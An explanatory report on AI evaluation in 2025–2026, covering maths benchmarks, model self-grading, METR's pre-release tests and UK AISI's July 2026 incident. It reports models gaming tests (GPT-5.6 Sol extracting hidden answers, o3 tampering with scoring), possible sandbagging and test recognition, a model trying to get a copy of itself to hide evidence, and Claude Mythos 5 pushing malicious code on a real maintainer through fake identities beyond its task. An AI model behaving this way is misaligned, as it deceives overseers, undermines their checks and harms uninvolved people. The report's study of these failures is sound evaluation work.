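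RedNote also planned to release its model for anyone to download, according to *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026). Outsiders could then rerun the model, which they could not do with the 2025 systems, though the solutions would be public by then. The investor Deedy Das said he had given the same problems to four other leading models and all four had scored 42. If he is right, the olympiad is now too easy to separate the best models, whoever marks it.

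### First Proof: research questions with unpublished answers

Research mathematics offers harder questions, but a question with a published answer may be in a model's training data, and one with no known answer is difficult to mark. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems by using ten questions from their own research that they had answered but not yet published. They released the questions in February 2026, published the answers in encrypted form to fix them in advance without revealing them, and posted readable solutions on 13 February.

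Anyone could try the questions, and Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that entrants had a week. Open entry made the results hard to interpret. Some entries appeared to come from long exchanges between a model and mathematicians, which the rules did not allow, and outsiders couldn't tell how much of the proof was the model's work. The organisers' next report, *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), calls the first round an "informal collaborative experiment" and presents the second as a proper benchmark.

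For the second batch, between March and June 2026, the organisers tested and graded the systems themselves. They accepted OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses that academic teams had built around public models, one from ETH Zurich and Aarhus, one from UCLA and one from Princeton. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that each system had 24 hours per problem and no human help once it had the question. Two or three mathematicians refereed each proof without knowing which system had written it. Harvard CMSA's *First Proof, Second Batch* (2026) lists the journal categories they used: essentially flawless, publishable with minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected.

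Seven of the ten problems received at least one proof in the top two categories. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns that this count combines the results of four systems and is not a 70 per cent score for any of them. The survey discloses that nine of its authors had worked on one of the four. *Nature* concluded that the systems had not matched top mathematicians.

The grades also measured more than correctness. Harvard FAS notes that a proof could need minor revisions because of mathematical errors or because it cited earlier work inadequately. A correct proof with poor references could therefore get the same grade as one with a small mistake.

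Referees sometimes disagreed, so some final decisions went against a referee's recommendation. Readers can see where this happened because the organisers published the individual recommendations as well as the editors' decisions. They also released the proofs, the systems' configurations and the reported costs. This is far more than either company released about its olympiad result, and it lets a mathematician who disagrees with a grade dispute the referee's reasons.

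Each batch can serve as a clean test only once, because a later model may have learned the published solutions in training. *Continual Graph Memory* ran its own system on the same ten problems after the solutions appeared. It turned off web search, but it recorded a problem as solved when the system's own review procedure accepted the proof, which is self-grading.

The third batch, released on 14 October with five systems, changed the scoring. A wrong proof could now earn a negative score, while a blank or an admitted partial result earned zero for correctness. If a correct proof earned one point and a wrong one lost one, to use invented values, a system would gain on average from submitting a proof only if it had a better than even chance of being right. The new rule penalizes a system for wasting a referee's time, but it also makes it impossible to compare scores from the second and third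 batches.

### FrontierMath Erdős: a proof checker as the marker

The second batch needed thirty referees to mark 39 proofs, and every new system needs another round of refereeing. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, replaces the referees with a program. The benchmark, which Epoch AI runs, has 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised and that nobody had settled by August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who keeps a public catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose them from 652 open ones as the most interesting and apparently difficult. Because the conjectures were unsettled, the test has no answer key that could leak, unlike the original FrontierMath.

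The model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A proof in Lean spells out every step, and a small program called the kernel accepts it only if each step follows from what came before. The kernel applies the same check to every proof and rejects one that is nearly complete.

Cheating is still conceivable, because a submission could prove a theorem that only resembles the conjecture or change a definition. If the conjecture were about prime numbers, redefining "prime" could make it trivial. Epoch therefore uses Comparator, a checker from the organisation that develops Lean. Comparator requires the statement and all the definitions behind it to match a trusted copy, rejects any extra assumptions, and replays the whole proof through the kernel, away from the environment where the model worked. Burnham writes that Lean itself surely has bugs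 but expects false acceptances to be exceedingly rare.

If the trusted copy misstates a conjecture, Comparator would accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. A public library maintained by Google DeepMind already contained Lean versions of 50 of the 68 statements. Epoch had AI write the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them. Burnham said at the launch that Epoch's staff are not Lean experts, that errors might remain and that Epoch was seeking further review. The statements are public, so anyone can check them for mistakes.

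Even a careful translation can require choosing between possible meanings of a problem. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which an AI agent worked on an Erdős problem about the "density" of a set of numbers. "Density" has several technical meanings. The agent disproved the claim under one and proved it under another, and the claim is still open under a third. When a problem was ambiguous, Bloom chose one version, usually the hardest, for the new benchmark.

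Epoch ran five models in the same harness, giving each model one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 solved none. The run cost roughly $20,000 per model at full budget, or about $10,000 for each conjecture Astra solved.

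Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, some with bigger budgets or a different setup, which brought its total to five conjectures. The table includes the attempts from the benchmark run.

| Conjecture | Result | Solved in | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 attempts | $47 to $271 |
| No. 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 attempts | $154 to $249 |
| No. 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
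| No. 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 attempts | $363 |
| No. 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 attempts | $617 |

No. 1, which dates from 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that in any such set of n numbers, the largest must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that, for any fixed fraction, there are sets whose largest number is below that fraction of 2ⁿ once n is large enough.

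All the attempts together cost more than $220,000. Epoch kept Astra's official score at two out of 68. Reporting five would have more than doubled the score by counting the best of several tries. Epoch also reported the failures, including 172 attempts at 56 other conjectures. When a company announces only that its model has solved a famous problem, readers usually don't learn how many others it failed to solve.

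Astra solved Nos. 74 and 126 again in all eight further attempts, each time for less than $300, while the other four models failed on both. The official result of two solutions against none could easily be luck on its own, but the repeats make that unlikely. They are good evidence that Astra was better at those two problems, although their set-up varied.

Running every model fairly was harder than checking the proofs. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch metered its spending at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol. The real prices were about twice as high, so attempts that appeared to stop at $300 had cost $545 to $572. Epoch later removed a solution to No. 1 from the official run because it had really cost $405. But Epoch couldn't correct the figures shown to Astra during the test. Astra's budget tool showed about $160 when it had really spent $300, and the model might have worked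 differently with the correct figure. A limit in dollars also lets a cheaper model do more reasoning, which is suitable for comparing value for money but not mathematical ability.

The Lean requirement probably makes every model look weaker than it is, because a model can find a correct argument and then run out of money translating it into Lean. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, on distances between points, its written proof took 18 pages, which a First Proof referee could have accepted. The later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines. Burnham explains that most of the extra length came from one deep result that the written proof could cite.

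Open problems do not stay open for long, either. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October, many of them in a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. Future models may train on those solutions, so Epoch plans to exclude any problem solved before a model's training data ends and compare all models on the rest. This guards against contamination but discards earlier successes. Astra's original run scores zero once the problems it solved are excluded. The filter also misses any proof that a developer has found but not published, which the developer could use to train its next model.

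### When a model marks the answers

Most written work has no proof checker and no panel of thirty referees, so testers often have a language model mark it. The model may mark its own answers, or those of other models from the same developer, too generously, a bias called self-preference.

A model may give its own answers higher marks because they really are better, so higher marks alone don't show self-preference. Suppose model A gives its own answers 80 points on average and model B's answers 70. If independent judges give the same answers 78 and 72, A overrated its own answers by two points and underrated B's by two. Four points of A's ten-point gap are then self-preference, and the other six reflect better answers. The independent judges could also be biased, which would distort this estimate.

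In *League of LLMs*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2025) found signs of favouritism within a family of models. They had eight models from early 2025 write questions, answer each other's and mark the answers, though no model marked its own. Scores within OpenAI's family were 9 points higher than scores across families, a statistically significant difference. The marking criteria for programming questions included readability as well as correctness, which left judges some discretion.

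*The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues, 2026) found no meaningful self-preference among three newer judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which marked short answers to questions about English and Kiswahili. To measure bias, the researchers counted how often each judge accepted an answer that the other two rejected, and compared the rate for models from the judge's own company with the rate for other companies' models.

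The two findings are compatible. Lelièvre and colleagues told their judges to compare each response with a list of accepted answers and to ignore only differences in capitalisation, hyphens and spaces. All three judges agreed on 92 per cent of the English answers and 97 per cent of the Kiswahili ones, so there was little room for favouritism. The majority vote gave further protection, since a judge that alone accepts a related model's wrong answer is outvoted. A single judge marking essays for style would have far more freedom, and testers would be unwise to assume the same result there.

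Models could also have an advantage on questions they wrote. *SemVerBench* (Chen and Liu, 2026) tested this with questions about software version numbers, written with help from three companies' models. Independent programs determined the answers, so no model did any grading. The largest advantage on questions from a model's own company was 10 points, for GPT-4.1, and was not statistically significant. Gemini did significantly worse on its own company's questions. But with only 60 questions from each source, the usual test would miss an advantage smaller than about 11 points.

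A model's marking of proofs can be compared with the referees' verdicts from the second batch of First Proof. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) builds a test for automatic markers from the 39 refereed proofs and the errors the referees found. It blocks the First Proof site because its automatic markers can search the web and could have read the referees' reports there. It leaves out one system whose proofs were full of errors, and keeps only the remaining proofs on which the referees agreed. This makes the reference verdicts more reliable but removes the proofs that expert readers found hardest to judge, so a model could do well on this test and still be a poor substitute for a referee on a disputed proof.

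## METR's pre-release tests: an outside evaluator under a confidentiality agreement

METR is a non-profit research group that tests whether AI models could cause a catastrophe by acting on their own. It worries mainly about models that could greatly speed up AI research or keep themselves running without human help. METR brings its own tasks, runs the model on them and scores the results, often before the model's release. The developer supplies the model, sets the schedule and answers METR's questions about how it trained the model, though METR usually can't check the answers.

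METR lists 15 evaluation reports, from GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. Developers cooperated on 12 of them, and the other three cover Chinese models that anyone can download. METR takes no payment for this work, though companies give it free use of their models.

METR's main measure is the 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long people typically take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure.

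To find a model's time horizon, METR has it attempt a large set of tasks, mostly in software. METR measures each task's length by the time humans take to do it, using times mainly from contractors. Models succeed less often on longer tasks, so METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which the success rate is 50 per cent. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from November 2025, METR used 170 tasks and estimated this length at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

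### What OpenAI gave METR, from o3 to GPT-5.6 Sol

| Model | METR's report | Length of test | What OpenAI provided besides the model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 15 days | Some internal test results | 1 h 30 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 weeks | Reasoning text in some tests, answers to a checklist | 2 h 15 min |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2 weeks | Reasoning text in some tests, answers to a checklist | 2 h 42 min |
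| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | Not stated | Reasoning text, a "railfree" version, a harness guide, updated answers | None that METR endorses |

METR had the least to work with for o3. It tested earlier checkpoints, versions saved before the final model. TechCrunch quoted METR's warning that it had done the work "in a relatively short time" and only with "simple agent scaffolds" (basic harnesses). METR expected more elicitation to raise the scores, so its estimate of 1 hour 30 minutes was probably too low. According to OpenAI's summary, METR noticed no sign of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) in o3's outputs, but a sandbagging model might have revealed it only in its internal reasoning.

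Four months later, OpenAI let METR read GPT-5's reasoning in some of the tests. OpenAI reports that an automatic monitor built on its o4-mini model checked 789 runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging. People who read the reasoning found that GPT-5 sometimes considered whether it was being tested, and in one run it correctly named the METR task it was working on. METR thought a sufficiently capable model could undermine tests like these, but that GPT-5 was very unlikely to be able to do so undetected.

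METR also sent OpenAI a checklist of assurances. OpenAI answered, for example, that it had not artificially suppressed the abilities METR was measuring, had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and knew of no technique that would drastically improve its performance. An outsider can't see these things from test results. METR wrote in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that the answers increased its confidence in the GPT-5 results. But in its next report, on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR said it had not verified OpenAI's statements and was assuming they were true. OpenAI would be taking a risk by lying in writing, but whoever filled in the checklist could also have been mistaken.

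The schedule for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max left METR much less than two weeks of useful testing. METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November and another on 7 November. On 11 November OpenAI told METR that the later checkpoint was the final one. On 12 November it said that a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally rerun the tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. The published figures all date from after the bug notice, except those labelled as coming from an early checkpoint.

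OpenAI also did not apply zero data retention when it provided the reasoning text, so it could have stored the tasks METR sent. ARC Prize tries to prevent this exposure by contract. METR examined reasoning from only 81 runs, 31 of them on its own research tasks. The lack of protection may be one reason the number was so small.

METR did have enough computing power for this model. It allowed 32 million tokens per attempt and saw only modest gains beyond five million. It also tried OpenAI's Codex harness, which gave an estimated time horizon of less than an hour, though not on exactly the same tasks. A developer's own harness therefore doesn't always get the most out of its models, although CAIS got better results with Codex than with a plain harness on SWE-bench Pro.

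Testing just before release is also late for the risks that METR studies. A dangerous model could do harm inside the company or be stolen before its release. METR pointed out that if it had found serious risks in GPT-5, the best time to act would have passed before it got access.

METR's solution was to estimate how capable the developer's next models might be. In November 2025 it projected that OpenAI's models would have a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026 in the worst case, and judged that even a model with a 20-hour horizon would not be capable enough to pose the dangers it was considering. Seven months later, its standard estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours. That was below both figures, but the confidence interval extended to 40 hours.

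METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may have to skip some model releases entirely because its capacity is limited.

### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, the model's raw reasoning and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safety restrictions. It also told METR about incidents of misbehaviour inside the company. METR still couldn't get a reliable measurement, because the model cheated too much.

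METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. It detected more cheating from Sol than from any public model it had tested with the same harness, though it didn't publish the rate. Sol's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts.

| How METR scored the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
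|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Scoring a cheating attempt as a failure makes the estimate too low if the model could have done the task honestly, while scoring it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most. The resulting interval is too wide to be useful, since 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

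The estimates differ so much because METR fits a logistic curve to the logarithm of task length, which assumes that each doubling of task length cuts a model's odds of success by the same factor. Suppose a model completes 90 per cent of 15-minute tasks and 50 per cent of eight-hour tasks, so that its time horizon is eight hours. If counting cheating as success raises the eight-hour figure to 75 per cent, the odds of success are 9 to 1 at 15 minutes and 3 to 1 at eight hours, which is five doublings longer. The odds then need another five doublings to fall from 3 to 1 to even, which puts the time horizon at 256 hours, although the model in this example was never tested on a task longer than eight hours.

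METR has few very long tasks with which to correct such an extrapolation. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. When an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached a time horizon of at least 16 hours, METR said this was the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. Both higher estimates for Sol are far above that limit.

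Counting cheating runs as successes raised Sol's time horizon more than twentyfold, but it had made much less difference in earlier tests. METR found 14 cheating runs by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and counting them as successes raised its time horizon from about 2 hours 45 minutes to 3 hours 48 minutes.

METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models, and that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores OpenAI shared. The conclusion is probably right, but it rests partly on OpenAI's own test results because METR's independent measurement failed.

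METR also concluded that Sol did not reach "Critical", the highest risk level in OpenAI's safety framework, for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) makes the stronger claim that no GPT-5.6 model reached even the lower "High" level. METR's summary does not address that claim.

Treating cheating as failure gives the lowest of the three estimates, which suits a developer that wants to show its model is safe. But METR had applied the same rule to o3 more than a year earlier, so it did not choose the rule to make Sol look less capable.

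### Keeping the answers from the model during the test

Sol obtained answers during the test, whereas ordinary contamination happens in training. In one task it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden checks, and in another it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Models taking SWE-bench Pro had done something similar when they copied fixes from a project's stored history. Whoever holds the test set therefore has to keep the hidden material from the model during the test, as well as from its developer.

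This is hard to prevent because a model needs a working computer to do a long software task, and the scoring program often has to interact with that computer. Epoch AI can check a Lean proof away from the environment where the model worked. By contrast, a task that gives the model feedback on each attempt is harder to separate from its scoring, because the feedback reveals something about the hidden checks.

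Testers also have to detect cheating. METR found it in roughly 1 per cent of o3's attempts, but the rate varied a lot between tasks. On a task that asked the model to speed up an operation on a graphics chip, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) explains that METR looked for unusually high scores on its research tasks and inspected those runs by hand. That method would miss cheating that produced an ordinary score.

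By November 2025 METR was using an automatic monitor built on GPT-5 to detect cheating. It flagged 27 of 385 runs by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and METR's staff confirmed 14 of them as cheating. The monitor had caught 95 per cent of known examples from other models, so it probably missed few familiar kinds of cheating, but nobody knows how well it detects new ones. Because undetected cheating counts as success, even the 11-hour estimate for Sol could be too high.

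METR notes that the amount of cheating also depends on the harness's prompts and the wording of the tasks. Another tester with more explicit rules might have found less cheating.

The cheating was also evidence about how Sol behaves, and METR found it partly reassuring. Sol misbehaved openly, and OpenAI's monitoring caught incidents that the company then shared with METR. METR took this as a sign that OpenAI would also notice more worrying tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports OpenAI's published estimate that in about 1 in 400 coding tasks taken from OpenAI employees' work, Sol did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to.

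Catching clumsy misbehaviour is only weak evidence that OpenAI would catch a model that was being careful. METR warned that a future model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying, because it might have learned to evade detection. In some of the incidents, Sol had already tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence.

Transformer also reports that Apollo Research, another outside tester, found that Sol mentioned being tested much less often than GPT-5.5 had. Sol may have been worse at recognising tests, or it may have recognised them without saying so. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reports that the research lab Transluce found that models behaved slightly differently depending on who they thought was asking. Older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do.

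METR believes that a test before release cannot show whether a model has learned to evade monitoring, because finding out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. In 2026, METR also pursued such access in separate projects inside Anthropic and OpenAI.

### What OpenAI could keep out of METR's reports

METR tested Sol under what it calls a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says in a footnote that it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review would check for confidential information and would not decide what METR could conclude about safety. METR says the review led to no changes in its conclusions, takeaways or tone.

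But METR adds that OpenAI "would have had the legal right to block" any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. It therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability". The GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report includes almost the same footnote.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. A tester must submit its work "for review and approval in writing prior to any publication or disclosure". Confidential information includes the outputs of any model the public can't yet use, and the tester's own work based on it. Another excerpt exempts results from versions OpenAI has made generally available. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so METR's contract may differ.

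METR published its summary on 26 June 2026, before OpenAI released Sol to the public. Under terms like these, OpenAI could have blocked every result in it. After the release, METR could have published findings about the public version without permission, but probably not findings that depended on the railfree version or the raw reasoning. Evaluators learn the most about a model's hidden abilities and intentions from those kinds of access.

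OpenAI says it reviews reports for factual accuracy as well as confidentiality, which is broader than the understanding METR describes. This could cause trouble if the two disagreed about how dangerous a model was, because OpenAI might regard METR's conclusion as inaccurate.

The redactions in METR's GPT-5 report give some evidence of how OpenAI has used its power. Sato, who works at METR, listed them: details and specific wording from the assurance checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had sent to OpenAI. He said none of them affected the conclusions. The missing checklist wording still matters to readers, because a carefully worded assurance can guarantee less than a summary of it suggests.

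OpenAI also let METR publish the unflattering finding that Sol had cheated too much to be measured. This is a good sign, although OpenAI was reporting similar behaviour itself. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI has ever blocked a conclusion by METR or another tester, and the published contract terms make even the agreement confidential.

OpenAI offers all its outside testers money or free use of its models, and says that payment never depends on the results. Some testers decline, including METR, which doesn't accept direct payment.

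The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, says outside assessments can confirm a developer's own tests, use different methods that may expose risks the developer missed, or supply expertise the developer lacks. It cites METR as an example of a group that brings different methods. The Forum also acknowledges practical difficulties, including a shortage of qualified testers and a lack of technical standards, which makes results hard to compare.

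The Forum's recommendations leave most of the control with developers, who choose when to involve outsiders and how deeply. The Forum advises giving testers "only the minimum information necessary", although it accepts that testers who use their own methods typically need more extensive access to the model. METR argues that some of the most important safety claims can't be checked without deep access to internal systems. A developer that follows the Forum's advice could therefore cooperate fully with a pre-release test and still leave those claims unchecked.

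### Attacks on METR in 2026

Developers have a legitimate reason to limit what they share, because an outside evaluator can be targeted by attackers. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier that year, which it considered near misses (METR, 2026).

In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models. A METR researcher had put the key on a personal cloud server, where an app written largely by AI silently failed to enforce its login check. Over three weeks, the attackers used about $600,000 worth of credits, which the model's developer had given METR for free. METR didn't notice sooner because it was used to heavy usage and strange error messages from its own evaluations. The key had no spending limit, and METR couldn't set one. The researcher had no access to sensitive models or data, and METR believes the attackers got nothing beyond the key.

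The May incident came closer to exposing developers' secrets. Attackers who may have wanted access to leading AI models systematically probed METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff. During the same period, a bug in METR's public website for viewing test records made some unpublished data accessible. The database was meant to hold only data from non-sensitive models, but METR had accidentally included some sensitive data, a category that covers outputs from private models and hidden reasoning.

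An independent security researcher found the bug and reported it. The attackers had probed the same part of the site in passing, but METR found no indication that they had discovered the bug or taken any non-public data. METR had earlier switched the service off after a tip about the attackers, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug.

METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public systems from its internal ones and added monitoring for unusual use of its keys. It already kept sensitive data behind internal barriers, which seem to have worked in the March incident. But every evaluator that receives private reasoning or an unrestricted model is another place someone could steal them from. The Frontier Model Forum wants testers to prove they can protect such access before they get it. That is reasonable, but small groups will find it harder to afford.

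### Whether developers act on outside findings

Even a well-run test does little for safety if the developer ignores the result. In November 2026 the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 1,120 distinct findings about leading models, drawn from 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The study classified 211 of these as adverse findings that might pose a credible safety hazard under developers' own published frameworks, and 179 of those met its criteria for significant risk.

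The study found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented for 154 of the 179 significant findings (86 per cent). A response counted only if it was a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and the company explicitly credited the finding.

The 86 per cent of findings counted as having no response would include any that a developer fixed quietly or without crediting the tester, so developers didn't necessarily ignore them all. Quiet fixes may be especially common after confidential tests like METR's, where the developer can learn of a problem and fix it before anyone publishes. The study also couldn't count findings that never became public. But the public can't tell a quiet fix from no fix, so the figure is still strong evidence that outsiders usually can't check whether an evaluation made any difference.

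OpenAI has shown that it can document its responses to outside reviewers. Before releasing its downloadable gpt-oss models in 2025, it asked outside experts, including METR, to review how it estimated the worst harm that someone could do by retraining them. OpenAI changed its method as a result, recorded which recommendations it had adopted and explained why it rejected the others. Recommendations about how to run a test are easier to accept, though, than a finding that a finished model is unsafe.

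The Belfer Center found documentation that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action. It compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in industries such as drugs, transport and finance, and concluded that formal rules for access, response and follow-up could make companies respond more consistently. The contract excerpts OpenAI has published give the tester many duties but don't require OpenAI to respond to the tester's findings.

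## Government institutes: state evaluators in Britain, the United States and the EU

METR refuses developers' money but still needs their permission to test an unreleased model. Taxpayers fund government evaluators, so they don't need developers' money either, and they can consult people with secret knowledge. The specialists who can judge a model's advice on designing a nuclear weapon mostly work for governments and can't publish an answer key, which is why Anthropic has worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration. A government can also write questions without giving them to developers in advance. But if the model runs on the developer's servers, the questions still pass through them, as ARC Prize's puzzles do.

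### Britain's institute and its voluntary access

Britain set up its AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023, and it is now part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. For its main tests of hacking ability, AISI builds the tasks, runs the models and scores the results. Developers let it switch off their cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests. In one recent investigation, it could also read the full private reasoning of models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

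Developers can withhold this access. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic released the model in September without first giving it to AISI, which had never happened before. Only American organisations got the model at launch. The decision may not have been entirely Anthropic's, because the company said it was working with the US government to widen access, and the Trump administration had restricted exports of the model's predecessor that summer. AISI was able to test Mythos 5.1 by October, too late to influence the release.

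UK AISI publishes some results for named models, including unflattering ones. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models, including a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, would sabotage safety research, and found no confirmed case. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five leading models in another AISI test cheated on hacking tasks and that most did not admit it when asked.

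The institute withholds details that could identify third parties or reveal its tests. In its October report on the incident described below, for example, it replaced the names of people, software projects and the test network with placeholders. Its agreements are also hard to judge from outside. Britain's 2025 memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI describe cooperation in broad terms but, unlike OpenAI's contract excerpts, don't specify who must approve a report before publication.

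### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 AISI was comparing an existing simulated network with a new one. It asked AI agents to break in and retrieve a protected piece of data, and ran seven models a total of 122 times. Claude Mythos 5 accounted for 43 of the runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for 35.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* says that the institute deliberately allowed internet access and had the developers' cyber classifiers switched off to measure the most the models could do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) agrees on both points. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute hadn't told the models to stay off the internet.

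In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations that had nothing to do with the test. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used invented identities to press its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it said that in several cases only human vigilance had stopped the agent.

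In some runs, AISI's own instructions wrongly put the intended solution off limits. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 received faulty instructions in ten runs and tried the forbidden route in seven. The error can't explain all of the behaviour, because agents sometimes acted against outsiders even with correct instructions. AISI also had no system for monitoring the test as it ran. The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. Staff stopped all the runs within about an hour.

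AISI is therefore mainly responsible for execution, since it wrote the instructions, opened the internet connection and was supposed to be watching. It accepted some responsibility, writing that its design choices had enabled the behaviour "to some degree". Anthropic had trained the model and let AISI run it without the usual filters. Responsibility was divided differently in three incidents that Anthropic had disclosed on 30 July. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Claude models reached the internet because of a misconfiguration in an outside evaluator's test environment, and nobody had meant to give them access.

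Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21 per cent, but this rate is a poor estimate of how often it would misbehave elsewhere. Some of the runs had faulty instructions. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used.

AISI no longer allows open internet access in this kind of test. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Anthropic says the institute has committed to keeping access off until it has stronger controls. Blocking access protects outsiders but removes tools a real attacker would have, so the new scores may understate what a model can do.

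### Two investigations of the same run

On 23 October AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had done this. They shared findings as they worked. A few researchers on each side could read the complete transcripts, and a larger group saw versions with sensitive details removed.

Neither Anthropic nor AISI was a disinterested judge, since Anthropic would look better if the test's faulty set-up explained the behaviour, and AISI would look better if the model's character did. Both were still fairly frank. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" and said it had never seen such deception of real people in its own tests or earlier incidents. It was a little more lenient about the model exceeding its task, because Mythos 5 had tried permitted methods first and the faulty instructions had made it very hard to succeed with them.

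Both groups replayed the run with a simulated internet, changed what the model knew and watched what it did next. Anthropic added to the model's earlier reasoning the thought that its actions might harm real people. In replays from early in the run, this edit cut the share in which Mythos 5 began the attack from 83 to 13 per cent. Once the attack was well under way, the model stopped by itself in only 2 per cent of replays, and edits showing that the developers were real raised this to 5 per cent. Anthropic suggested that the model had built up a kind of "momentum".

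*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's version. On a long task, the harness periodically condenses the model's work into a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. With about four additions, Mythos 5 would usually say, if asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16, it attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

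Anthropic's early edits had a large effect and AISI's factual edits had none, but the two results don't necessarily conflict. AISI started its replays when the model was about to submit the code, and Anthropic also found that late warnings had little effect. Anthropic also put the warning into the model's reasoning, whereas AISI put facts into a summary. A model might be influenced more by a conclusion it appears to have reached itself. Neither group seems to have separated these two explanations.

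Järviniemi and colleagues also looked at how Mythos 5 justified its actions. It often said the maintainer was part of the simulation, for reasons that didn't support this. For instance, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer using such an assistant would have the same file. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found favoured the conclusion that let the model carry on, so they suspect "motivated reasoning".

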